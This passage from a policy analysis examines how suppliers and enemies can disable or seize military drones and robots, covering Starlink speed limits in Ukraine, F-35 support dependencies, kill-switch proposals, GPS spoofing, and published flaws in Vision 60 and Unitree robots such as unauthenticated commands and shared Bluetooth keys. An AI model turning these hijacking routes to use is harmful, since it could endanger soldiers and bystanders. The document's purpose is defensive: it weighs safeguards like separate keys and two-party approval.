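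Another global outage the next month interrupted a US Navy test off California. Two dozen drone boats floated without a connection for almost an hour, according to the Reuters report in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Starlink had also struggled in Navy tests that April, when operators tried to control many boats and aircraft at once. If 24 boats in one small area each send video at 8 megabits a second, together they need 192 megabits a second of the capacity available there.

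Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the military accepts these weaknesses because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. That trade is reasonable for a boat that can safely wait an hour, but less so for an armed boat whose crew can call off an attack only by satellite.

### Cutting off Russian drones

SpaceX does not offer Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops have used smuggled terminals since 2023. In the fall of 2025, the Russian drone unit Rubicon began putting them on cheap fixed-wing Molniya-2 drones. *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), from the independent Russian news site Meduza, explains that this let pilots hunt moving targets 20 to 80 kilometers behind Ukrainian lines.

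Russia had no good substitute for Starlink. Its Gonets satellites carry only about 19.2 kilobits a second (Lapaiev, 2026, *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*), and video at 8 megabits a second needs more than 400 times that.

On January 29, 2026, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his team had contacted SpaceX about Russian drones using Starlink. By January 31, Starlink terminals in Ukraine had a speed limit, which DroneXL (2026) put at 75 to 90 kilometers an hour. It said Ukrainian brigades could have the limit removed from their registered terminals. Meduza reported that a terminal restarted automatically if it exceeded 90 kilometers an hour for two minutes. A Russian drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour would cover 6 kilometers in that time, so its pilot would lose the connection well before the drone reached a target far behind the front.

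A speed limit doesn't block stationary terminals, such as those at Russian command posts, so Ukraine and SpaceX drew up a whitelist of approved terminals. Owners registered theirs through Delta, the Ukrainian military's command system, or Diia, a government app (Kolomychenko, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Anyone with several terminals had to bring them to a government office, to make it harder for collaborators to register terminals for Russia.

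SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on February 5, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, though Russian military bloggers had reported losing service the day before.

Ukraine had avoided such a step for two years because many of its own terminals were also unverified. Volunteers and soldiers had bought them privately, and some feared that the government would use the register to seize them. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. If the owners of 2% of those had missed the deadline, 1,000 terminals would have stopped working. Some soldiers complained of trouble reconnecting.

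The block hurt Russia more. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian troops were attacking less in some areas because they had lost communications, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an interest in saying so, but OSW also found that Russian communications had deteriorated. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

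Kolomychenko argues that Russia can replace Starlink by extending fiber-optic lines to the front, building chains of radio repeaters and using some drones to relay signals to others. These methods take more work, and none gives a drone 80 kilometers behind the lines as good a connection.

### A speed limit for Ukraine

Eight months later, during a dispute between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukrainian crews had the same problem. On the morning of October 14, 2026, Ukraine's military reported that drones with terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, had begun losing their connection above 160 kilometers an hour. The threshold fell to 60–80 kilometers an hour the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

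A Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 180 km/h. An interceptor drone has to fly faster than that to catch one from behind, so a speed limit of 160 km/h on its satellite link would make its pilot lose control during the chase. A limit of 60 km/h would affect even a truck on a good road. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, wrote that the restrictions made some of Ukraine's best interceptors "practically useless" for much of October.

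It is still unclear who ordered the limits. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that "any limits on speed or usage" are up to the military and ultimately the president. He later said Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Trump denied ordering the restrictions, according to *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026), a blog post that draws on Associated Press and CBS reporting. Western news outlets cited sources who said the administration was responsible.

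Ukraine asked for a speed limit in January to stop enemy drones quickly without touching them. The limit worked just as well against Ukraine in October. The White House memorandum of June 2026 protects US forces from interference by companies, but it does not protect allied armies from similar interference by the US government.

### Adding a second network

Two networks are much more reliable than one if they fail independently. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, a drone that can use only one is without a link for about 88 hours a year, compared with less than an hour for a drone that can use either.

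Adding a second satellite terminal that uses another operator's network is less useful if the same government can pressure both operators. The second terminal also adds weight, uses power and gives an intruder another way in.

Ukraine already had a small backup from Eutelsat, a French company. Eutelsat said in April 2025 that Germany was paying for the service, which had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine at the time. On October 27, 2026, the Ukrainian company HIMERA and the Danish company GomSpace announced successful tests of OBRIA NANO, the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network, which had gone into orbit on a SpaceX rocket. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one place for only about ten minutes at a time, so Ukraine would need many more satellites to keep a drone connected.

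Other countries are spending more. Canada is backing a secure network, Telesat Lightspeed, with a contract worth 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. Krištopaitytė (2026) presents it as a possible second source for Ukraine in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*. The European Union plans a network of about 290 satellites, called IRIS², for around 2030. Neither project would have helped an interceptor pilot in October. On December 1, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) described militaries "scrambling for alternatives" in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*.

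### The F-35 and the rumored switch

The best documented argument about an exporting government's power concerns a crewed aircraft, the American F-35 fighter, whose program twenty countries have joined. In early 2025 a rumor spread on social media that the United States could disable the jets remotely, and two US allies said publicly that they were reconsidering future fighter purchases. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon office that runs the program responded on March 18, "There is no kill switch."

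Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on its website, calls the rumor of a kill switch in the F-35 unsubstantiated. The Pentagon has also denied the rumor, but both want to sell more jets, so their denials alone prove little. Still, nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and the US government doesn't need one to limit what a foreign F-35 can do.

An exporting government's fastest way to interfere with a weapon it has sold is probably through networked services. The F-35 relies on a partly cloud-based system called ODIN for maintenance records, parts orders and other support. Losing access to ODIN would not make a jet crash, but ground crews would have to track thousands of parts some other way.

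Withholding mission data would take longer to have an effect. These files describe the radars and other threats a pilot may meet, so that the jet's computers can recognize them, as a target library does for a drone. Defence Security Asia describes the files as under US control. An air force that stopped getting new files could keep using its old ones until an enemy changed its radars. After that, the air force's pilots might fly toward a missile battery that their aircraft could not identify.

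Withholding software updates and spare parts works more slowly still. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, from the defense site The War Zone, points out that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney have kept key rights to technical data, and that the supply chain centers on the United States. Losey (2025), in *Allvin*, reports that even the US Air Force regrets not getting F-35 data rights, because the lack of them has slowed its repairs. A small foreign air force is unlikely to have got better terms.

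A country can keep aircraft flying for years after its supplier cuts off spare parts. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, and Washington then cut off support. Iran took parts from some jets to repair others, smuggled in more parts and learned to make a few. It flew F-14s throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s and still had some in 2025. An F-35 depends much more on software, so it would probably be harder to keep useful for that long.

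An exporting government's simplest option is to withhold delivery. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defense system, and never delivered the jets Turkey had ordered.

### Could a buyer break free?

Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defense, told a radio program in February 2026 that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means bypassing the manufacturer's restrictions to run unapproved software. Tuinman would not elaborate, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) noted that outsiders cannot verify the claim.

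If the jet checks signatures on its software, Dutch engineers would have to bypass that check without disrupting the programs that keep the aircraft flying. They would then have to write and test their own updates. If they succeeded, they would no longer need American approval for software, but they would still need American parts.

Tuinman also argued, according to TechSpot, that the dependence is mutual because the Americans need Rolls-Royce engines made in Britain. This is only partly right, because Rolls-Royce makes the lift system that lets one version of the F-35 land vertically, while Pratt & Whitney, an American company, makes the main engine. Stopping British deliveries would hurt the US Marine Corps, which flies that version, but would have little effect on the US Air Force's version.

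Tuinman made a stronger point when he said that the F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters. That could remain true for years against an enemy whose radars do not change much, but a buyer cannot know in advance how long the advantage would last.

Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, writes that relying on American defense technology reduces sovereignty, but argues that Britain can develop its own AI and other advanced equipment without giving up the alliance. For a country that already flies the F-35, this option mainly affects future purchases.

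### The pause of March 2025

Fears about the F-35 grew partly because the United States had just withheld support from Ukraine. It paused military aid on March 3, 2025, three days after Trump and Zelensky argued on camera in the Oval Office. It also stopped sharing some intelligence, and the American company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to satellite images supplied through a US government program. The United States resumed aid and intelligence sharing on March 11, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

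The United States did not switch off any weapon during the pause in intelligence sharing, and Ukrainian crews could still fire the American rockets and missiles they had. But a crew that depends on American intelligence to find a target 70 kilometers away loses part of its weapon's usefulness as soon as the intelligence stops, while an ammunition shortage may take weeks to reach the front. Withholding information can therefore work nearly as fast as withholding a satellite link.

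EurAsian Times' *NO “Kill Switch” In F-35!* connects US actions toward Ukraine with allies' worries about their own jets. A week after the pause in US support for Ukraine ended, the Pentagon denied that the F-35 has a kill switch. Allies had already seen Washington stop and restart that support within eight days without using a secret switch.

### Zittrain's proposal

Some people think exported weapons should have a kill switch. In June 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including tanks and helicopters. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, responded with "The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry" in *Scientific American*.

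Zittrain's main idea was to give weapons an expiry date. A tank or anti-aircraft missile would stop working on a set day unless it received a coded "renew" signal, which satellites would routinely send. If someone stole the weapon, its owner would withhold the signal. Zittrain later said in *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (Johnson and Alluri, 2015) that he probably should not have used the term "kill switch", and that he wanted a "perfectly open one" that buyers agreed to.

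He considered three possible holders of the switch. The buyer was the easiest choice, since Iraq could then have disabled the tanks it lost. If the exporting government held the switch, the weapon would become "a service rather than a product", and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. His most radical choice was the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto the switch's use.

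How well the scheme works depends on the time between renewals. In *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, JonZittrain (2014) suggested renewal every six months or so. ISIS used captured equipment to take the Mosul Dam on August 7, 58 days after the city fell. If the tanks' expiry dates had been spread evenly over six months, about two-thirds of them would still have worked by then, whereas none would have with monthly renewals.

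If codes expire after a short period, an enemy can more easily disable a weapon by jamming its renewals. Several Slashdot readers objected that ISIS could have disabled the Iraqi army's tanks that way. Zittrain overlooked this risk when he said in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that a hacker could at most keep an expired weapon working. A tank can keep working through a week of jamming if it starts requesting its next code 30 days before the old one expires, but not if it needs a new code every day.

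An enemy who captures a weapon also has time to look for the kill switch and remove it. Readers of the security blog post *Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014) thought that anyone with a tank in a workshop would eventually succeed. Zittrain accepted this but said that the delay could still be useful. He was probably right about a modern tank whose gun and engine depend on computers, but the argument is much weaker for a rifle or an old mortar.

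Armies keep weapons for decades, and switches in new ones would also do nothing about those already in warehouses. Zittrain conceded that the world has too many small arms for switches to affect the supply much, and he wanted switches mainly for medium and heavy weapons. He also worried that exporters who trusted the switches would sell more weapons, which would make matters worse if enemies then learned to defeat the switches.

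One Slashdot reader, a former Marine, suggested thermite grenades as a cheaper solution. They burn hot enough to ruin a gun or an engine, and Marine tank and artillery crews carried them and trained to use them on any equipment they had to abandon. Grenades need no code, and no foreign government can set them off. But they work only if soldiers stay long enough to use them, and the soldiers at Mosul fled.

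### Does any exported drone have a switch?

There is little public evidence of remote switches in exported weapons. *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (De Luce, 2011) reports specialists as saying there was no evidence of them outside nuclear weapons. David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency called the idea "incredibly risky", because an enemy might obtain the weapon and learn its secrets. These comments long predate the present generation of drones, so they do not establish whether such drones have remote switches.

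Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of drones and missiles, claimed in an October 2026 post that most Western weapons have a kill switch. The post, *Most Western weaponry comes with a hidden catch* (2026), uses the term for any critical dependence, including software updates and targeting data, and identifies no drone with a built-in switch. The company was also advertising its own weapons as free of such controls.

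An older story is that France gave Britain codes to disable Argentina's French-made Exocet missiles during the Falklands War in 1982. Zittrain repeated it, qualified with "reportedly". An Exocet of that period found its target with its own radar, and public descriptions mention no receiver for a stop command. France could more plausibly have given Britain technical details that helped British ships confuse the missile's radar.

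### A hidden switch or open dependence

An exporter that wants to be able to stop its customers' weapons could hide a kill switch in them or rely on the customers' need for its services. The table compares a hidden switch with three kinds of dependence that customers know about.

| Means | Time to take effect | Can the supplier deny using it? | Can the supplier undo it? | Cost to the supplier's reputation |
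|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden switch | Seconds, if the signal gets through | Yes, until someone finds the switch | Perhaps, but the buyer will try to remove it | Very high, for every weapon it sells |
| Satellite link | Minutes to days | Partly, because outages also happen by accident | Yes, within a day | High |
| Mission data and software | Weeks to years | Partly, because updates are often late | Yes, once the buyer installs the missing files | Moderate, since buyers knew of the risk |
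| Spare parts | Months to years | Partly, because shortages are common | Slowly, as repairs catch up | Moderate, for the same reason |

A hidden switch would surprise the weapon's user, but the supplier may be able to use it only once, because other customers would immediately search their own weapons. They might also find the switch before the supplier uses it. If 19 foreign air forces each had an independent 1% chance of discovering a switch in any given year, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one of them found it within ten years.

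A secret switch is also useless as a threat, because making the threat reveals the secret. A buyer's open dependence on a supplier can influence the buyer's decisions before the supplier withholds anything. The supplier can also adjust how much it withholds. In October 2026 someone lowered Ukraine's speed limit and then raised it again, and could have repeated this many times.

When a supplier uses open dependence, its customers start looking for alternatives, as they did with satellite networks that same month. But replacing a fleet of fighters may take them ten years, and a supplier in the middle of a dispute may care more about the next few days.

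Before a crisis, buyers can measure how much they depend on foreign support. An air force could disconnect one squadron from every foreign network for 30 days, give it no outside parts or updates, and count how many aircraft were fit to fly each morning. Like the disconnection test for AI models, this exercise would not reveal anything hidden. Engineers would need the source code and chip designs to search for a secret switch, and exporters rarely hand those over.

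## Enemy attacks on the control link

An enemy has to attack the control link or the computers at either end of it, because it can't cancel a weapon's satellite service or withhold its spare parts. Some attackers only intercept transmissions. Others block commands, feed the weapon a false location, send it their own commands, or change its software. News reports tend to call all of these "hacking" a drone, although someone who can watch a drone's video may not be able to steer it.

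### Listening and blocking

In late 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American Predator drones. US forces found similar recordings on other laptops in 2009, and The Wall Street Journal first reported this that December. The drones sent their video unencrypted, so the militants could record it with a $26 program for downloading satellite broadcasts.

The laptops prove that militants intercepted the video. Officials found no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone or disturbed its flight, and intercepting the video could not have done either, because the militants were only receiving a signal. Still, militants who saw their own street in the video would know to leave. According to the Journal, officials had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

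Blocking the control link gives an attacker no information and no control. Jamming stops many drones in Ukraine, but what a drone does next depends on the instructions its owners loaded before launch. Legged robots may also be vulnerable to delays on the link. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs and fall. That is probably too pessimistic for most models, which balance using onboard computers, and the same survey calls delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for ordinary handheld control. Still, a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 meters a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to severely injure a bystander.

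### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone. NATO had said only that operators lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over western Afghanistan. President Obama then asked for the drone back, which left little doubt that it was genuine.

How Iran got the drone is much less certain. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and then sent false satellite navigation signals. The drone supposedly landed in Iran while its computer calculated that it was at its base in Afghanistan. If this is true, Iran used the drone's lost-link program to capture it. American officials blamed a malfunction.

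One test gives the engineer's account some support. In June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small civilian helicopter drone from several hundred meters away. The drone's computer calculated that the drone was climbing and made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over. But that drone used the open civilian signal. Military receivers can use an encrypted one, which is far harder to imitate, and a drone like the RQ-170 would normally also carry motion sensors that track its position without any signal. A malfunctioning drone could also have glided down and survived mostly intact. Iran's capture of the drone is proved, but the engineer's account of how it was done is not, because Iran has published no flight data that would settle the question.

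Iran gained from the capture either way. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials said copied the RQ-170's design.

### Giving orders to a robot dog

The clearest recent evidence that outsiders could command a military robot concerns the Vision 60, a four-legged machine made by the American company Ghost Robotics. The US Air Force has used it to patrol bases, and in 2024 the US Army sent one to Saudi Arabia to be tested with a rifle mounted on its back.

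*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a version of the Vision 60 robot whose control link had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the operator's tablet and send any valid command over Wi-Fi or a mobile phone network. The link was based on MAVLink, a drone protocol with optional message signing designed to prevent such forged commands. Someone close enough to the robot could also plug a device into its network sockets or USB port, which had no authentication either.

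A second notice, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), covers a later version of the operator's app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its camera feeds, move it or trigger its emergency stop. An attacker with a modified app could connect during a legitimate session without the operator noticing. An attacker could also intercept traffic to disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

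If an emergency stop doesn't require authentication, anyone on the network can trigger it. Neither notice reports an attack in the field or states whether military customers run the same software, and they may well not. But both notices reported that no fix was available.

### Malware at an American drone base

An attacker who changes a weapon's software can gain all the other powers, and the change may remain after the link is secure again. Infecting a nearby computer achieves much less.

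In October 2011, Wired reported a computer virus at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. Its sources said the virus recorded pilots' keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it. The Air Force confirmed an infection but disputed this account, saying the program was a common nuisance that stole login details and had reached a support network through portable hard drives. It also said the flight controls were on a separate system and pilots never lost the ability to fly safely.

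No evidence has emerged that anyone used this malware to steer a drone or even aimed it at the base. The incident shows that an infected drive can spread malware to a network without an internet connection. Crews used those drives to carry maps and mission files between computers, so banning them would have required another way to move the files.

### The weaknesses in Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes cheap four-legged and humanoid robots. Its Go2 robot dog costs $1,600, according to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). Security researchers have found serious flaws in several Unitree models, partly because they could afford to buy the robots.

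In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the Go1, an older Unitree model, started a remote connection every time it was switched on. The documentation didn't mention the connection service, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal notice of the flaw, explains that Unitree, or anyone else with a valid key to the service, could take complete control of the robot. Unitree revoked the known key within days, but AHA! points out that the company could create another. Owners who wanted to be safe had to remove the service themselves.

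TechBullion published what appears to be Unitree's reply. According to the reply, the service was for demonstrating remote control to customers, the robot is offline by default, and the files were not hidden because anyone could log in and see them. The last argument is weak because a buyer has little reason to search a robot's files for a service nobody mentioned. The evidence proves that the connection existed and gave full control, but not that Unitree meant to use it against customers.

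That September, the same two researchers published a second flaw, which did not depend on the manufacturer's service. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that four models, the Go2, B2, G1 and H1, contained the same encryption keys for their Bluetooth setup function. Makris had already posted the keys online in July. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take over a robot completely. The researchers say an infected robot could then infect others nearby, but no one has reported such an attack. Their public demonstration only restarted a robot.

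The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On September 29 it said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. British police in Nottinghamshire were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris said the police had ignored his warnings.

Unitree's G1 humanoid also sent sensor and status data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator, according to Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) in *Cybersecurity AI*. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the servers are in China and that a separate update program on the robot can also receive commands. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, other companies' robots may well have similar flaws.

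These machines have some military use. In 2023, US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot that The War Zone identified as a Go1, the model with the undeclared connection. Martina reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot with soldiers on an exercise. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer wheeled model, the AS2-W, appeared in joint military drills in or near Mongolia in 2026. There is no public evidence that any of the armed Chinese robots has the flaws researchers found in 2025, and an army could replace the robots' software before using them.

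In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of firms that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). In July the US communications regulator banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds (Scripps News, 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). The import ban does not affect robots already in the country or American robots with open control links.

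### What auditors found in American weapons

In October 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a review of weapon cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017. It found that Pentagon testers had discovered serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one test, the testers made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

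Programs were also slow to fix the problems. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed test results as unrealistic because testers had more access than an enemy would. That objection is fair for some tests, but testers often had only days, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years on a target. GAO did not name the weapons, so readers can't tell from its findings how many were autonomous or whether testers could have fired anything.

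In March 2021, GAO reported that access to experts had improved and testing had increased. But three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A contractor may charge extra to add protection later, or may find that the weapon's computer is too slow for it. The Army memo of September 2025 reported 25 severe flaws in one supplier's application on a new command network, which suggests that some of the old problems persisted.

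The Pentagon also has fewer people to look for such problems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The House's negotiated defense bill for fiscal 2027 includes a section on the office's leadership and the availability of its annual reports.

#### Monitoring weapons while they operate

Testing before a weapon enters service can't detect an intruder who gets in afterward. The previous year's defense act therefore set up a demonstration of near real-time monitoring on weapon platforms, which section 219 of the negotiated bill also covers. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, contains an earlier version of that section. Under that version, the demonstration would add at least three platforms and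 run until September 30, 2028, with further reports due in January 2028 and January 2029. The Pentagon would also study how to feed the data into its command and maintenance systems. If the final section keeps those terms, monitoring will remain an experiment on a few platforms.

Monitoring can reveal that a computer is running a program for the first time, or that a command came from an unfamiliar station. It suits a ship or a large drone that stays in contact for hours. It is much less useful for an attack drone with a ten-minute flight, which may hit something before an analyst reads the alert.

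The same House text proposed a department-wide program for reporting AI failures and weaknesses, under which contractors could report in good faith without punishment. In the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before operations continued. That could keep a known flaw from going unfixed for years, but commanders who need the weapon urgently will want exceptions.

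### One key for a thousand robots

Unitree's identical Bluetooth keys are a real example of a problem that any large fleet can have. Consider an army with 1,000 robots, each with a 0.1% chance per year of leaking its key because someone captures it, steals it or copies its memory. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632, or about 63%

This figure is the same whether or not the robots share a key. If they do, any leak exposes the whole fleet, so an average of 632 robots a year become vulnerable, compared with one a year if each robot has its own key.

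An army can also give each group of robots its own key. With 20 groups of 50, each key has about a 4.9% chance of leaking each year, which makes an average of 49 robots vulnerable. Group keys are far better than one key for the fleet and still let an operator stop 50 robots with a single message.

Separate keys help less if they are all stored in one place. If a headquarters computer holds all 1,000 keys and there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals them, the thefts would expose an average of about ten robots a year, ten times as many as keys leaked from individual robots would. Sabouri notes that Spot, a robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics, uses a separate key for each device.

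A leak is also hard to notice, because the owner still has the key after a thief copies it. Once the army discovers the leak, it has to replace the key on every robot that uses it. A robot that is out of contact at the time will miss the change. It will then reject commands its owner sends with the new key and still accept commands the thief sends with the old one.

### When a kill switch is worth having

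Adding a kill switch doesn't automatically make a weapon safer, because an enemy may steal the switch. Its benefit is the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance that someone needs it and the chance that it works. Designers then have to subtract the average harm caused by misuse, error and theft. The example below uses invented numbers for one fleet over one year.

| Event | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Average per year |
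|---|---|---|---|
| The switch stops a runaway weapon | 1.6% (needed 2%, works 80% of the time) | 50 prevented | 0.8 prevented |
| An enemy steals the switch and uses it | 1% | 30 caused | 0.3 caused |
| Someone triggers it by mistake | 5% | 4 caused | 0.2 caused |
| An authorized holder misuses it | 0.5% | 20 caused | 0.1 caused |

The switch saves an average of 0.2 lives a year, so it is only just worth having. If the chance of theft rose above about 1.7%, the switch would cause more deaths than it prevented. A shared key with a 63% yearly chance of leaking would put the chance of theft above that limit even if the enemy exploited only one leak in 20.

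An enemy's use of the kill switch also causes more deaths than an accident, because an enemy will wait until the weapon is protecting someone, whereas an accident happens at a random moment, usually a quiet one. The owner's chance of stopping an out-of-control weapon may be lower than in tests, since there could be heavy jamming that day.

The calculation should count only harm that nothing else would prevent. If a timer that ends each attack after ten minutes would already have saved half of the 50 people, the switch's benefit falls to 0.4 lives a year, and the switch is no longer worth adding.

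A kill switch makes most sense for a weapon that operates for a long time near civilians and is harmless once it stops, such as an armed patrol robot. It makes least sense for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, since the crew on board can switch it off by hand. For a small attack drone that flies for a few minutes, a timer may provide most of the same benefit without a radio receiver.

### What the defenses cost

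Most of the weaknesses in the Vision 60 and Unitree robots have known remedies. In a survey of 130 publications, Sabouri rates protections for communications at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, which means they are in regular use or close to it. Defenses against tricking a robot's sensors or operator score only 3 to 5. These ratings are a rough guide because the survey relies mostly on research into other machines, such as cars and drones. The table compares four ways to make a stolen or forged command less dangerous.

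| Defense | What it limits | Cost in speed | Cost in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | How many weapons one leak exposes | Stopping the fleet takes many messages | A replacement station needs every key |
| Two-party approval for fleet-wide commands | Theft or misuse by one person | The order waits for a second person | One absent person can block it |
| A stop that only makes safe | Damage from a false stop | Restoring the weapon takes time | A moving vehicle may still hit someone |
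| Receive-only monitoring links | Commands sent through the monitoring connection | Fixes need another route | Staff can't request missing data |

A station that sends 20 commands a second needs 50 seconds to stop 1,000 drones individually, and a drone flying at 50 meters a second covers 2.5 kilometers in that time. A digital signature, like the one on a software update, avoids most of this delay because one signed message can stop every drone. The signature is typically 64 bytes, compared with six for a MAVLink tag, but the extra length matters little unless the link is very slow or badly jammed. However, an enemy who steals the private key from headquarters could sign a message that stops every drone.

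Two-party approval reduces that risk. An army could give keys to three officers and require any two of them to approve a fleet-wide command. If an enemy has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, the chance of stealing two is about 0.03%. If each officer is unavailable 5% of the time, then 0.7% of the time too few are available to approve a command, compared with almost 10% when there are only two officers and both must agree. These figures assume that thefts and absences are independent, so the officers should not all work in one building. The rule should cover only commands to the whole fleet, because an operator who sees a bus beside the target has no time to find a colleague and must be able to abort that attack alone.

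A stop that disables only the warhead or gun does less damage if the command is false, and the crew can reverse it. In the example above, suppose such a stop halved the deaths from theft, error and misuse but prevented only 40 deaths instead of 50 when it worked. It would save an average of 0.34 lives a year, more than the full kill switch. But it would do little against a drone boat speeding toward a pier, because the boat itself is the danger. Designers could add a slower second step that stops the engine, under stricter approval rules.

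Contractors and the monitoring program in the defense bill can use a receive-only link, because neither needs to give a weapon orders in flight. A data diode can enforce this restriction in hardware. The crew still needs an uplink to call off an attack, but the weapon's receiver is easier to check if it accepts only a few short commands and no software.

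## Legal duties and responsibility

Separate keys, timers and stop circuits cost money, so whether a weapon has them depends partly on what the law and the buyer require. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The older laws of war require an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military, but they don't require that a weapon be able to receive the order. The Pentagon has the most detailed public rules on this capability.

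### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains four duties that bear on stopping a weapon. Operators must have clear procedures to switch a weapon's functions on and off. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or get more input from an operator. The military must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that misbehave in use. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or an outsider's interference could do.

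Engineers can meet these duties in many ways. A "clear procedure" could be a switch that works only before launch, and a timer could satisfy the time limit. The duty to be able to deactivate a misbehaving system comes from the department's ethical principles for AI, so it arguably doesn't cover a weapon that picks targets by simple fixed rules.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a remote kill switch or a person's approval for each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a Congressional Research Service analyst's explanation that this judgment doesn't mean manual control. A person can study the area and decide to send the weapon, which then works alone.

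Three officials must agree in the senior review that most new autonomous weapons need. Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment, not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

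In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review.

The exemptions and the waiver remove the senior review but not the duties on stopping a weapon. An exempt gun still needs a clear way to switch it off, but fewer senior people check that it has one. Under the defense act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. A weapon could therefore be in combat for weeks before Congress hears of the waiver.

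The directive is an order to the department's own people. The military can discipline an officer who ignores it, but an internal policy generally gives an injured civilian no right to sue.

### The rewrite due in September

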